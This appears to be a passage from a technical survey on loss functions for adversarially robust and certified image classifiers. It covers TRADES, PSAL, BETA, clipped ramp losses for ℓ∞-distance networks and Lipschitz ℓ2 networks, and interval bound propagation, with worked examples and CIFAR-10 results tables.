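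The bounds barely exceed the certified error on test images. Their tightness depends largely on the reference distribution, which Mustafa and colleagues centred on a network trained on 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They computed the bound on the remaining 30%. The CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing when they chose the reference without data. The bound became vacuous when they trained without the divergence penalty.

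Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The guarantee applies only to a network that draws random weights and votes over noisy copies, so it no longer holds if a user fixes one set of weights. Mustafa and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and used the bounded loss only to compute the certificate.

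## Deep image classifiers: adversarial training with losses that carry consistency guarantees

A generalisation bound needs the ramp loss only after training, but the consistency results are a reason to train on a loss like φ_ρ. In deep networks, training with convex substitutes for the ramp raised robust accuracy by about half a percentage point over the usual losses. Over the same period, adding generated training images raised it by more than 13 points.

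### Cross-entropy and TRADES

The standard method is adversarial training with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the attack usually takes 10 steps of size 2/255 per image.

The main alternative is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It splits the robust error into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an adversary can push across the decision boundary. The loss has one term for each part:

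cross-entropy at x + β · the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such lists, and β is a weight, often 5. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class has probability 0.9 at x and 0.6 at the worst perturbation. Adversarial training gives a loss of 0.51. TRADES with β = 5 gives 0.11 + 5 × 0.23, or about 1.24. The penalty does not depend on the label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere near x pays only the first term.

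### Building a loss from the ramp

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, start from the supremum-based loss φ(m), where m is the worst-case margin. If α is the ordinary margin and the slope of φ is never steeper than ν, then

φ(m) = φ(α) + [φ(m) − φ(α)] ≤ φ(α) + ν(α − m).

They call the right-hand side a smooth adversarial loss. It is an ordinary loss plus a penalty on how far the adversary can lower the margin.

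With many classes, the first term becomes a sum of φ(f_y − f_j) over the wrong classes j, where f_y is the true class's score. The second becomes ν times the largest change, in ℓ2 norm, that the adversary can cause in the vector of differences f_y − f_j. The sum replaces the loss of the multi-class margin because that loss is not differentiable everywhere.

The theory applies when φ is the ramp loss φ_ρ or any other loss that is 1 at negative margins, falls steadily, and is 0 beyond ρ. In training, Awasthi and colleagues replaced φ with a convex upper bound, log₂(1 + exp(−α/ρ)) for two datasets and exp(−α/ρ) for the third.

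### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

An H-consistency bound relates the excess surrogate loss to the excess error within a given set of classifiers H, such as the networks of one architecture. Write R(f) for the robust error, R_ρ(f) for the average adversarial loss built from φ_ρ, and R* and R_ρ* for their lowest values in H. The theorem is

R(f) − R* ≤ R_ρ(f) − R_ρ* + M_ρ − M.

M_ρ and M are the minimizability gaps of the two losses. A loss's gap is its lowest average over H minus the average of the lowest conditional risk at each input. It measures how much the loss rises because one classifier has to be used for all inputs. The theorem also requires that, for each input, some classifier in H keeps the scores of every two classes at least ρ apart and in the same order throughout the perturbation radius.

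For example, take linear classifiers with unit weights, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4. Two equally likely inputs, both labeled +1, are 0.5 from the origin in directions 120° apart.

- A weight vector halfway between them gives both a worst-case margin of 0.15. The robust error is 0 and the ramp loss is 0.625.
- A weight vector pointing at the first input gives it a worst-case margin of 0.4 and misclassifies the second. The robust error is 0.5 and the ramp loss is 0.5, which is the minimum.

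Either input alone could have a ramp loss of 0, so M_ρ is 0.5, while M is 0. For the second classifier the bound is 0.5 ≤ 0 + 0.5 − 0, so the gap M_ρ equals the error that remains after minimising the ramp loss.

When labels are certain, as for clearly labeled photographs, the theorem gives φ_ρ no advantage over cross-entropy. Every lowest conditional risk is then 0, and the inequality reduces to R(f) ≤ R_ρ(f), which holds because the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. Adversarial cross-entropy in base-2 logarithms satisfies the same inequality, since its loss on a misclassified input is at least 1.

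Awasthi and colleagues argue that the gaps vanish in practice because it is not hard to reach 100% adversarial accuracy when training on the training and test images together. This shows that a network can fit those images, but zero robust error on the whole population is a much stronger condition.

The guarantee for the smooth loss is weaker still. It bounds R(f) − R* by the smooth loss minus R_ρ*, the lowest value of a different loss, so the bound may stay above zero even when the smooth loss is at its minimum. For a linear classifier with unit weights, the adversarial penalty is the constant νε. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.109 and ν = 1/ρ, this adds 0.917 to the loss of every such classifier, so the guarantee allows a robust error of 91.7% even for a perfect one.

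Awasthi and colleagues also prove that TRADES is inconsistent for linear classifiers. Their example has four inputs, with ε = 0.1. Two have the label +1, at (0, −0.109) and (0.994, −0.109), and their reflections through the origin have the label −1. The weight vector (0, −1) classifies all four with a margin of 0.109, so its robust error is 0. But if the four inputs are equally likely and the penalty weight is 1, TRADES has a lower loss for a vector that points almost straight at (0.994, −0.109), which has a robust error of 50%.

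Minimizing the smooth loss built on φ_ρ gives the right vector if ρ = 0.109, but at ρ = 1 it also gives a robust error of 50%. As on the two segments, the width ρ has to match the smallest margin. In this setting, every continuous loss of the margin fails on some distribution, so one example is not enough to rank two losses.

### The comparison with TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues tested their training algorithm, PSAL, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. They compared it with a well-tuned version of TRADES by Sven Gowal and colleagues (2020), using the same WideResNet architectures. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. Both methods used 10-step attacks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, averaged the weights over training, and kept the checkpoint that did best on 1,024 held-out images. Neither used extra data. Results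 are means of three runs.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered images: TRADES | PSAL | AutoAttack: TRADES | PSAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70-16 | 85.34% | 86.63% | 57.05% | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 34-20 | 85.21% | 86.71% | 56.70% | 57.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 84.33% | 86.07% | 55.19% | 55.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 70-16 | 60.56% | 62.25% | 29.93% | 30.63% |
| SVHN, 34-20 | 93.03% | 94.31% | 57.84% | 58.08% |

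PSAL does better in every row, by 1.3 to 1.7 points on unaltered images and 0.2 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack. Its gains were 1.1 to 2.7 points under a weaker attack, 40 steps of gradient descent on the margin, so more than half of the apparent advantage disappears under AutoAttack.

This is good evidence that PSAL is a slightly better training method, but it doesn't test the theory, because the two methods differ in the ordinary loss term, the penalty, and how they weight the two. The training settings also fall outside the theorem. With 10 classes and ρ = 1, the derivation requires ν to be at least 3, but the experiments used ν = 1 and squared the length in the penalty. If one wrong class is close, with a margin of 0.3 that the adversary can cut to 0, the training loss is about 0.89 while the adversarial ramp loss is 1, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound.

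*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extended the construction to losses closer to cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, these losses beat the same TRADES baseline by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack, again without extra data and with an unbounded convex function in place of φ_ρ.

### Bounded losses in deep networks

A direct test would be to train a deep network adversarially on the ramp or sigmoid loss itself, but the main experiments of Awasthi and colleagues and of Mao and colleagues don't include this. The closest is a comparison without an adversary, in which Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs on each loss. One of their losses is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. With two classes, this equals the sigmoid loss of the margin.

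| Loss | Largest possible value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −ln p | unbounded | 92.59% | 70.93% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, 2(1 − √p) | 2 | 92.03% | 69.87% |
| 1 − p | 1 | 90.35% | 8.99% |

Mao and colleagues attribute the collapse on CIFAR-100 partly to optimisation difficulties and partly to a guarantee that weakens with the number of classes. The optimisation difficulties may come from small slopes at the start of training. An untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so the slope of the loss with respect to the true class's score is 0.99 for cross-entropy, 0.099 for the generalised version and 0.0099 for 1 − p. With 10 classes, the slope for 1 − p is 0.09, which is apparently enough for training.

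Generalised cross-entropy (middle row) is bounded and trains almost as well as cross-entropy, so a bound on the loss does not by itself prevent learning. Training suffers when the loss saturates on examples the network has yet to learn. The ramp saturates more completely than 1 − p, and an adversary pushes more examples into its flat part.

### A different diagnosis: the attacker has the wrong objective

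In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) keep cross-entropy as the learner's loss but argue that the attacker should not maximise it. To cause misclassification, the attacker should instead maximise the margin violation, which is the amount by which some wrong class outscores the true one.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, for a cross-entropy of 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, for a cross-entropy of 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first, although only the second causes a misclassification.

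With two classes, cross-entropy is a decreasing function of the margin, so this cannot happen. With K classes, it can happen only when the highest cross-entropy within the radius is between ln 2 and ln K, or 0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes. Above ln K, the true class's probability is below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher probability.

The usual adversarial training objective bounds the robust error from above, because no perturbation of an input causes a mistake if the true maximum of the cross-entropy there is below ln 2. Robey and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that this formulation voids all guarantees on robustness. Their own objective, the cross-entropy at the perturbation with the largest margin violation, is a tighter upper bound. For two classes the objectives coincide, so their method is inconsistent in the same way as the convex losses described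 earlier.

Their attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack":

1. For each wrong class j, run a separate gradient attack that raises f_j − f_y.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest f_j − f_y.
3. In training, take one step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

On CIFAR-10 this means nine attacks per image instead of one, and the cost grows with the number of classes.

BETA measures robustness well. With 30 steps, it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. A targeted attack already included in AutoAttack did equally well or slightly better with the same number of steps, so BETA's advantage over standard practice is its simplicity.

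When used for training, BETA mainly affects robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, and tested both the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and the last one. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images.

| Training method | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
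|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Robustness falls by 2 to 4 points between the best and last checkpoints for the first three methods, and by 0.2 points or less for BETA. The methods are much closer at the best checkpoint, so early stopping gives most of the benefit. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong attack objective. One small network on one dataset is weak evidence for that, and more training data also reduces robust overfitting.

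### What the leading models use

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench*, which surveyed it in July 2026, lists 98 CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the newest from 2024. The best has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. (A chart caption in the same paper puts the top of the range at 64%, which contradicts this.)

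That model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a change made after adversarial training that blocks small variations of a network's internal features around their average. The strongest model without it is a WideResNet-94-16 with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with TRADES at β = 5 on 500 million images, mostly synthetic. They took the recipe from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which used up to 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

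In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call the recipe the state of the art. They keep its TRADES loss and add a term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model.

The published numbers allow a rough split of the gains on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES to PSAL, WideResNet-70-16, no extra data | 57.05% to 57.46% | 0.4 points |
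| No extra data to generated data, TRADES, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.05% to 70.69% | 13.6 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, TRADES, generated data | 67.31% to 70.69% | 3.4 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 to 94-16, with about ten times the data | 70.69% to 73.71% | 3.0 points |

The second row overstates the effect of data somewhat, because other training settings also changed, but the ranking agrees with a more controlled study. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models, varying the loss, network size, number of attack steps and whether they used a million synthetic images. The choice between cross-entropy and TRADES made a sizeable difference without synthetic images, but when they were added, the difference shrank and network size mattered more. Nobody seems to have published PSAL or BETA training at the scale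 of the leading models, so it is unknown whether their gains hold at that scale.

Scaling up computation has limits too. Debenedetti and colleagues found that robust accuracy grows like the 0.01 power of computation, so ten times the computation would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that level off near 90%, then compared this with human performance. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Counting the other 7,371 as correct, the three would average 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or drawn a convincing object of another class. Excluding those images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This is weak evidence because the team judged its own model's failures, but if the estimate is about right, no loss will bring the benchmark's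 robust error close to zero without departing from human judgement.

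## ℓ∞-distance networks on CIFAR-10: a clipped hinge loss that cannot train alone

The image classifiers in the previous section were trained on convex substitutes for the ramp loss. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, trained deep networks on the ramp itself, which they call the clipped hinge loss. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%. The ramp worked only in combination with cross-entropy. When trained on the ramp alone, the network stayed at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes.

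### A margin that doubles as a certificate

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness* replaced this with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input coordinate and its matching weight, plus a bias b. For x = (0.3, 0.5), w = (0.1, 0.9) and b = 0, the output is 0.4. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) builds whole networks from these neurons.

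If an adversary changes every input coordinate by at most ε, the gap between each coordinate and its weight changes by at most ε, and so does the largest gap. The output of each first-layer neuron therefore changes by at most ε. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the class scores, so the network has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ∞ norm at any depth.

In the worst case, the true class's score falls by ε while another class's rises by ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε. The prediction therefore cannot change if the margin exceeds 2ε, which is 16/255, or about 0.063, at ε = 8/255. Certifying an input takes one ordinary evaluation of the network. The corresponding factor for ℓ2 networks is √2, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that neither factor can be improved using only the network's Lipschitz constant.

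Zhang and colleagues prove that ℓ∞-distance networks can fit any reasonable training set robustly, using a two-layer construction. The first layer has one neuron per training image, with that image as its weight vector, so it computes the distance from the input to every training image. The second layer can then be set so that each class's score is minus the distance to the nearest image of that class. At a training image the true class scores 0, so the margin is the distance to the nearest image of any other class. In CIFAR-10 that distance is about 0.21 or more for every training image, well above 0.063.

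This network has memorised its training data, and the theorem gives no guarantee about new images. But it implies that a poor fit to the training set is a failure of optimisation.

### Why the plain hinge loss failed

The original method minimised the hinge loss max(0, θ − margin). This loss is zero exactly when every training image has a margin of at least θ, so a threshold θ just above 16/255 should have been enough, but the method used 80/255. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above 80/255 at the end. Even after 4,000 passes over the data, the share was below 2.5%.

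For all the other images the loss is θ − margin. Its average is therefore almost exactly θ minus the average margin, and θ no longer affects the gradient. Raising one image's margin from 0.05 to 0.08 makes it certifiable, while raising another's from 0.20 to 0.23 does not change whether it is certifiable, but both lower the loss by the same amount. Maximising the average margin picked the wrong line on the two segments for the same reason.

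Lowering θ below 48/255 reduced certified accuracy even on the training images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the original method's use of ℓp distances during training. The gradient of an ℓ∞ distance is nonzero for only one weight per neuron, the one with the largest gap from its input. The original method therefore trains with the ℓp distance ‖x − w‖_p, which every coordinate affects, and raises p from 8 to 1000, where the distance is almost the same as ℓ∞.

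The smoothed neurons are no longer 1-Lipschitz. For a vector with d coordinates, the ℓp length can be up to d^(1/p) times the ℓ∞ length, so a network of L layers can have a Lipschitz constant of up to d^(L/p). The CIFAR-10 network has six layers of distance neurons, of which the first takes 3,072 inputs and the others 5,120. The table gives the resulting bound and the margin that would certify an image at 8/255 if the constant were that large.

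| p | Largest possible Lipschitz constant | Margin needed at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 568 | 35.6 |
| 32 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 1.05 | 0.066 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.063 |

Early in training, then, an image can exceed a threshold of 0.31 and still be very close to the decision boundary. Once it does, the hinge loss stops increasing its margin. When p rises, the margins collapse, and by then the gradients are too sparse to rebuild them. A smaller θ makes the hinge loss stop increasing margins even sooner.

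The bound of 568 is a worst case. To measure the constant in practice, Zhang and colleagues took trained networks, set p back to 8, and searched near each test image for the fastest change in the scores. The average was 123.5 for the network trained with the old loss and 121.5 for one trained with their new loss. The smoothed network is about as sensitive with either loss, so the new loss's advantage must come from handling that sensitivity better.

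### Cross-entropy first, the ramp later

The new objective for a training image is

λ · cross-entropy(s · scores) + min(1, max(0, 1 − margin/θ)).

The second term is the ramp loss φ_ρ with width ρ = θ. The weight λ falls as p rises:

| Passes over the data | p | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 101 to 1,250 | rises from 8 to 1000 | falls from 0.1 to 0.0005 |
| 1,251 to 1,300 | ∞ | 0 |

Cross-entropy drives most of the learning early in training. It has no threshold, so it keeps enlarging margins however large the Lipschitz constant is. The scores are multiplied by a factor s because a distance network cannot scale them up itself. Suppose the true class leads each of nine rivals by 0.2, three times the margin needed to certify the image. With s = 1, cross-entropy gives the true class a probability of only 12% and a loss of 2.12, barely better than the 2.30 for guessing. With s =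 20, the probability is 86%. Training adjusts s along with the weights, and s can be dropped afterwards because it does not change which class scores highest.

The ramp takes over as the network becomes nearly 1-Lipschitz and the margin starts to mean something. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for clipping the hinge loss at 1:

- cross-entropy already deals with misclassified images;
- images that are still misclassified late in training have little chance of becoming robust, so effort is better spent on the others;
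- the clipped loss is closer to the certified error, which counts every failure as 1.

With θ = 48/255, the certified error on the training images is at most 1.5 times their average ramp loss. The ramp loss itself is not quite an upper bound, because an image with a margin of exactly 16/255 has a loss of 2/3.

The table compares the two objectives on the same CIFAR-10 architecture.

| ℓ∞ radius | Hinge: unaltered images | Hinge: certified | New: unaltered images | New: certified |
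|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.33% | 50.94% | 60.61% | 54.12% |
| 8/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| 16/255 | 55.05% | 19.28% | 48.50% | 29.04% |

The gain grows with the radius. At 8/255, the best result from bound propagation in the same comparison was 34.97%. The new network's accuracy was 41.84% under an attack with 100 gradient steps, so its robust accuracy is between 40.06% and 41.84%, a much narrower range than for the ℓ2 network described at the start. At 2/255, by contrast, a conventional network with a much slower verifier reached 60.5% and classified 78.4% of the unaltered images correctly.

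Longer training explains little of the gain. The new method ran for 1,300 passes, and with 800 it still reached 39.61%.

### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues tuned five objectives separately at radius 8/255.

| Objective | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with θ subtracted from the true class's score | 53.37% | 34.91% |
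| Cross-entropy plus ramp, λ fixed at 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy plus ramp, λ decaying | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy gains nothing on its own. Almost all of the improvement comes from adding the ramp, and the decay of λ adds less than a point. But no run combines cross-entropy with an unclipped hinge loss, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from clipping and how much from having a threshold term at all.

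Even at the old threshold of θ = 80/255, the new objective reaches 38.31%, five points above the hinge loss. It does best at θ = 48/255 and drops to 35.23% at 24/255. On the training images, the best threshold is close to the theoretical 16/255. The best ramp is wider on the test images, which is consistent with the trade-off over width in the generalisation bounds.

The weight on cross-entropy matters a great deal when it is held fixed.

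| Fixed λ | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.99% | 37.67% |
| 0.05 | 56.50% | 38.82% |
| 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| 0.01 | 50.48% | 38.05% |
| 0.005 | 47.51% | 37.03% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Results also vary more between runs as λ shrinks. At λ = 0.005, the accuracy on unaltered images has a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs, compared with 0.4 at λ = 0.02. At λ = 0, training fails completely because the ramp is flat at negative margins, so misclassified images give no gradient.

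An untrained network classifies some images correctly by chance, and those give a gradient, but it only reinforces what the network already predicts. If a network calls every image a cat, only the cat images contribute, and they push the cat score up further. Once every cat image has a margin above θ, the average loss is 0.9 and the gradient is exactly zero. The failed run probably ended in a state like this, since its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, which means that the tenth of the images it got right all had margins large enough to certify.

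### The gradient at a margin of −5

Every bounded loss has some version of this problem. The table gives the slope of four losses for a badly misclassified example with margin −5. The last column shows how many steps gradient descent would need, with step size 0.1, to raise the margin to 0 if it could adjust the margin directly.

| Loss | Slope at −5 | Steps to reach margin 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | 50 |
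| Logistic | −0.993 | 60 |
| Sigmoid | −0.0066 | about 1,600 |
| Ramp, any width | 0 | never |

Optimisers such as Adam, which Zhang and colleagues used, divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. This helps when all the gradients are small, but a gradient of zero stays zero. It also doesn't change how much examples contribute relative to each other, so under the sigmoid loss an example at margin −5 still contributes about 1/38 as much as one at margin 0.

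There are three common remedies, and the ℓ∞-distance networks use all of them.

A warm start trains the network on a non-saturating loss until most margins are positive, then switches to the ramp loss. In the last 50 passes λ is 0, so the ramp loss trains alone, but it starts from an already trained network. Training images still misclassified at that stage have no further influence. Ji and colleagues' two-stage method for linear classifiers also uses a warm start.

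**Annealing** changes the loss gradually during training. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(margin/s)) can start with a large width s, which is then reduced. At margin −5 its slope is 0.039 for s = 5, 0.0066 for s = 1 and 0.00009 for s = 0.5. Widening φ_ρ does not help, because it is flat at every negative margin for every ρ. It would have to be shifted to the left to have a slope there.

Mixing in an unbounded loss throughout training helps, even with a tiny weight. With λ = 0.02 and s = 1, the cross-entropy term has a slope of about 0.018 in the true class's score for an image at chance level, while the ramp's slope between 0 and θ is 5.3. The real ratio is probably less extreme, since s can grow during training. Adding this term turned a failed run into one with 39.24% certified accuracy.

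If the weight λ on the unbounded loss never decays, that loss keeps affecting the final classifier and can reduce its certified accuracy. In the table of fixed weights, increasing λ from 0.02 to 0.1 raises accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 points but lowers certified accuracy by 1.6 points.

### Losses for ℓ2 networks

Most work on Lipschitz networks concerns ℓ2 perturbations. These networks are usually built from layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of their input. A stack of such layers, with suitable activations between them, has Lipschitz constant 1.

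*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses one CIFAR-10 image to illustrate why the Lipschitz constant matters as much as the margin. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin fell to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. So the constant need not be 1, as long as the margin grows in proportion to it. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) applies this by training networks with large constants and matching the loss to the width of the margin.

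The distance between images with different labels limits how large their margins can be. If two such images are a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because otherwise some point between them would need two different predictions. Brau and colleagues therefore describe the losses for these networks as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget. The hinge loss max(0, √2·ε − margin) is zero for images already certified at ε, so it does not push their margins any higher. A common smooth alternative subtracts an offset from the true class's score and divides all scores by a temperature before applying cross-entropy. A higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

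Another approach adds a reward for large margins, giving the loss cross-entropy − γ·max(margin, 0). Lai and colleagues point out that if no margin exceeds 1/γ, the added term equals φ_ρ − 1, where φ_ρ is the ramp loss with ρ = 1/γ. So this loss, too, is cross-entropy plus a ramp. However, the ramp is so wide that no image ever reaches its flat right-hand end, so training keeps trying to increase the margins of images that are already safe.

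Lai and colleagues use the generalisation bound for the ramp loss to argue that a Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin. The bound implies that the average ramp loss on the training data is at least the error rate minus the complexity terms, so a network of low complexity cannot bring it to zero. But for CIFAR images with ρ = 2 this lower limit is negative and rules nothing out, because their complexity bound for a 1-Lipschitz network is the average Euclidean norm of an image divided by ρ, or about 14. Their measurements are more convincing, since no training image had a margin above 2, even when they increased γ.

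Their alternative, the logit annealing loss, is

−T(1 − p)^β · ln p,

where p is the probability of the true class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by the temperature T. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p)^β fades the loss out as an image becomes safe. The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to the margin, for two classes and γ = 0.5.

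| Loss | Margin −2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy with margin reward | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Logit annealing | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The logit annealing loss flattens only at large positive margins. It gives misclassified images a full-strength gradient, as the logistic loss does, so it can train a network from scratch. The gradient is still strong at a margin of 0.6, just enough for the largest standard test radius of 108/255, and almost zero at a margin of 2.

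Lai and colleagues also object that the gradient of the margin reward tends to infinity as p approaches 1. That is true of the gradient with respect to p, but the reward's slope with respect to the margin is a constant γ, so the gradient with respect to the weights does not diverge. The slope does jump at margin 0.

The gains from logit annealing are modest. On a small network for CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with it raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, its gains over cross-entropy with the margin reward were mostly below one point. In the larger network BRONet, it raised certified accuracy at that radius from 17.5% to 19.6% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, it lowered certified accuracy from 43.0% to 42.5%.

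### Certified accuracy from 2022 to 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the newest of these networks and collects earlier results. The architectures in the table differ mainly in how they keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. BRONet is by Lai and colleagues. All figures are for CIFAR-10 and ℓ2 perturbations.

| Network | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
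| LOT (2022) | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights (2026) | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet's layers, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
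| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL performs best at the largest radius and worst on unaltered images. Its designers also introduced the temperature into the offset loss, so part of that pattern may come from the loss rather than the layers. LipNeXt's loss, EMMA, is a form of cross-entropy that adjusts the offset for each image according to the closest rival class.

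A larger network alone does not help at large radii. Without extra data, the 256-million-weight LipNeXt does worse at radius 108/255 than a version a quarter of its size, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Training on generated images raises certified accuracy at that radius by about 12 points for BRONet's layers, far more than any change of loss in this section. According to a study that Brau and colleagues cite, doubling the training set adds about 5 points.

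On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion weights certifies 41.2% of images at radius 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 certifies 22.4% at that radius, up from 14.2% for LiResNet.

None of these figures is comparable with the 40.06% for ℓ∞-distance networks, because an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm up to about four times the largest radius in the table.

A margin certificate is also valid only if the Lipschitz constant behind it is not underestimated. Some ℓ2 networks estimate each layer's constant by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws of this general kind in the code of GloRo, a well-known method. In one demonstration, a model had certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test images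 at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many of them. An ℓ∞-distance network has a constant of exactly 1 by construction, so only rounding errors remain.

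## Networks certified by bound propagation: why cross-entropy remains the usual loss

The neurons of an ℓ∞-distance network give it a known Lipschitz constant. An ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. It has no such constant to rely on, so a verifier must compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin for each input. Certified training applies the loss to that bound, and the loss is almost always cross-entropy.

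### Intervals through two neurons

Take the input (x₁, x₂) = (0.5, 0.2) and a network with two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = a − b − 0.1.

Without an adversary, a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and the margin is 0.3. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 can put x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Interval bound propagation (IBP) then works forward:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5.
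2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The margin is at least the smallest a minus the largest b minus 0.1, which is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the input, even though the network is robust there. Both neurons stay positive, so the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.1 and never falls below 0.1. IBP's bound is too low because it combines the smallest a, which occurs at x₁ = 0.4, with the largest b, which occurs at x₁ = 0.6, and no single input has both.

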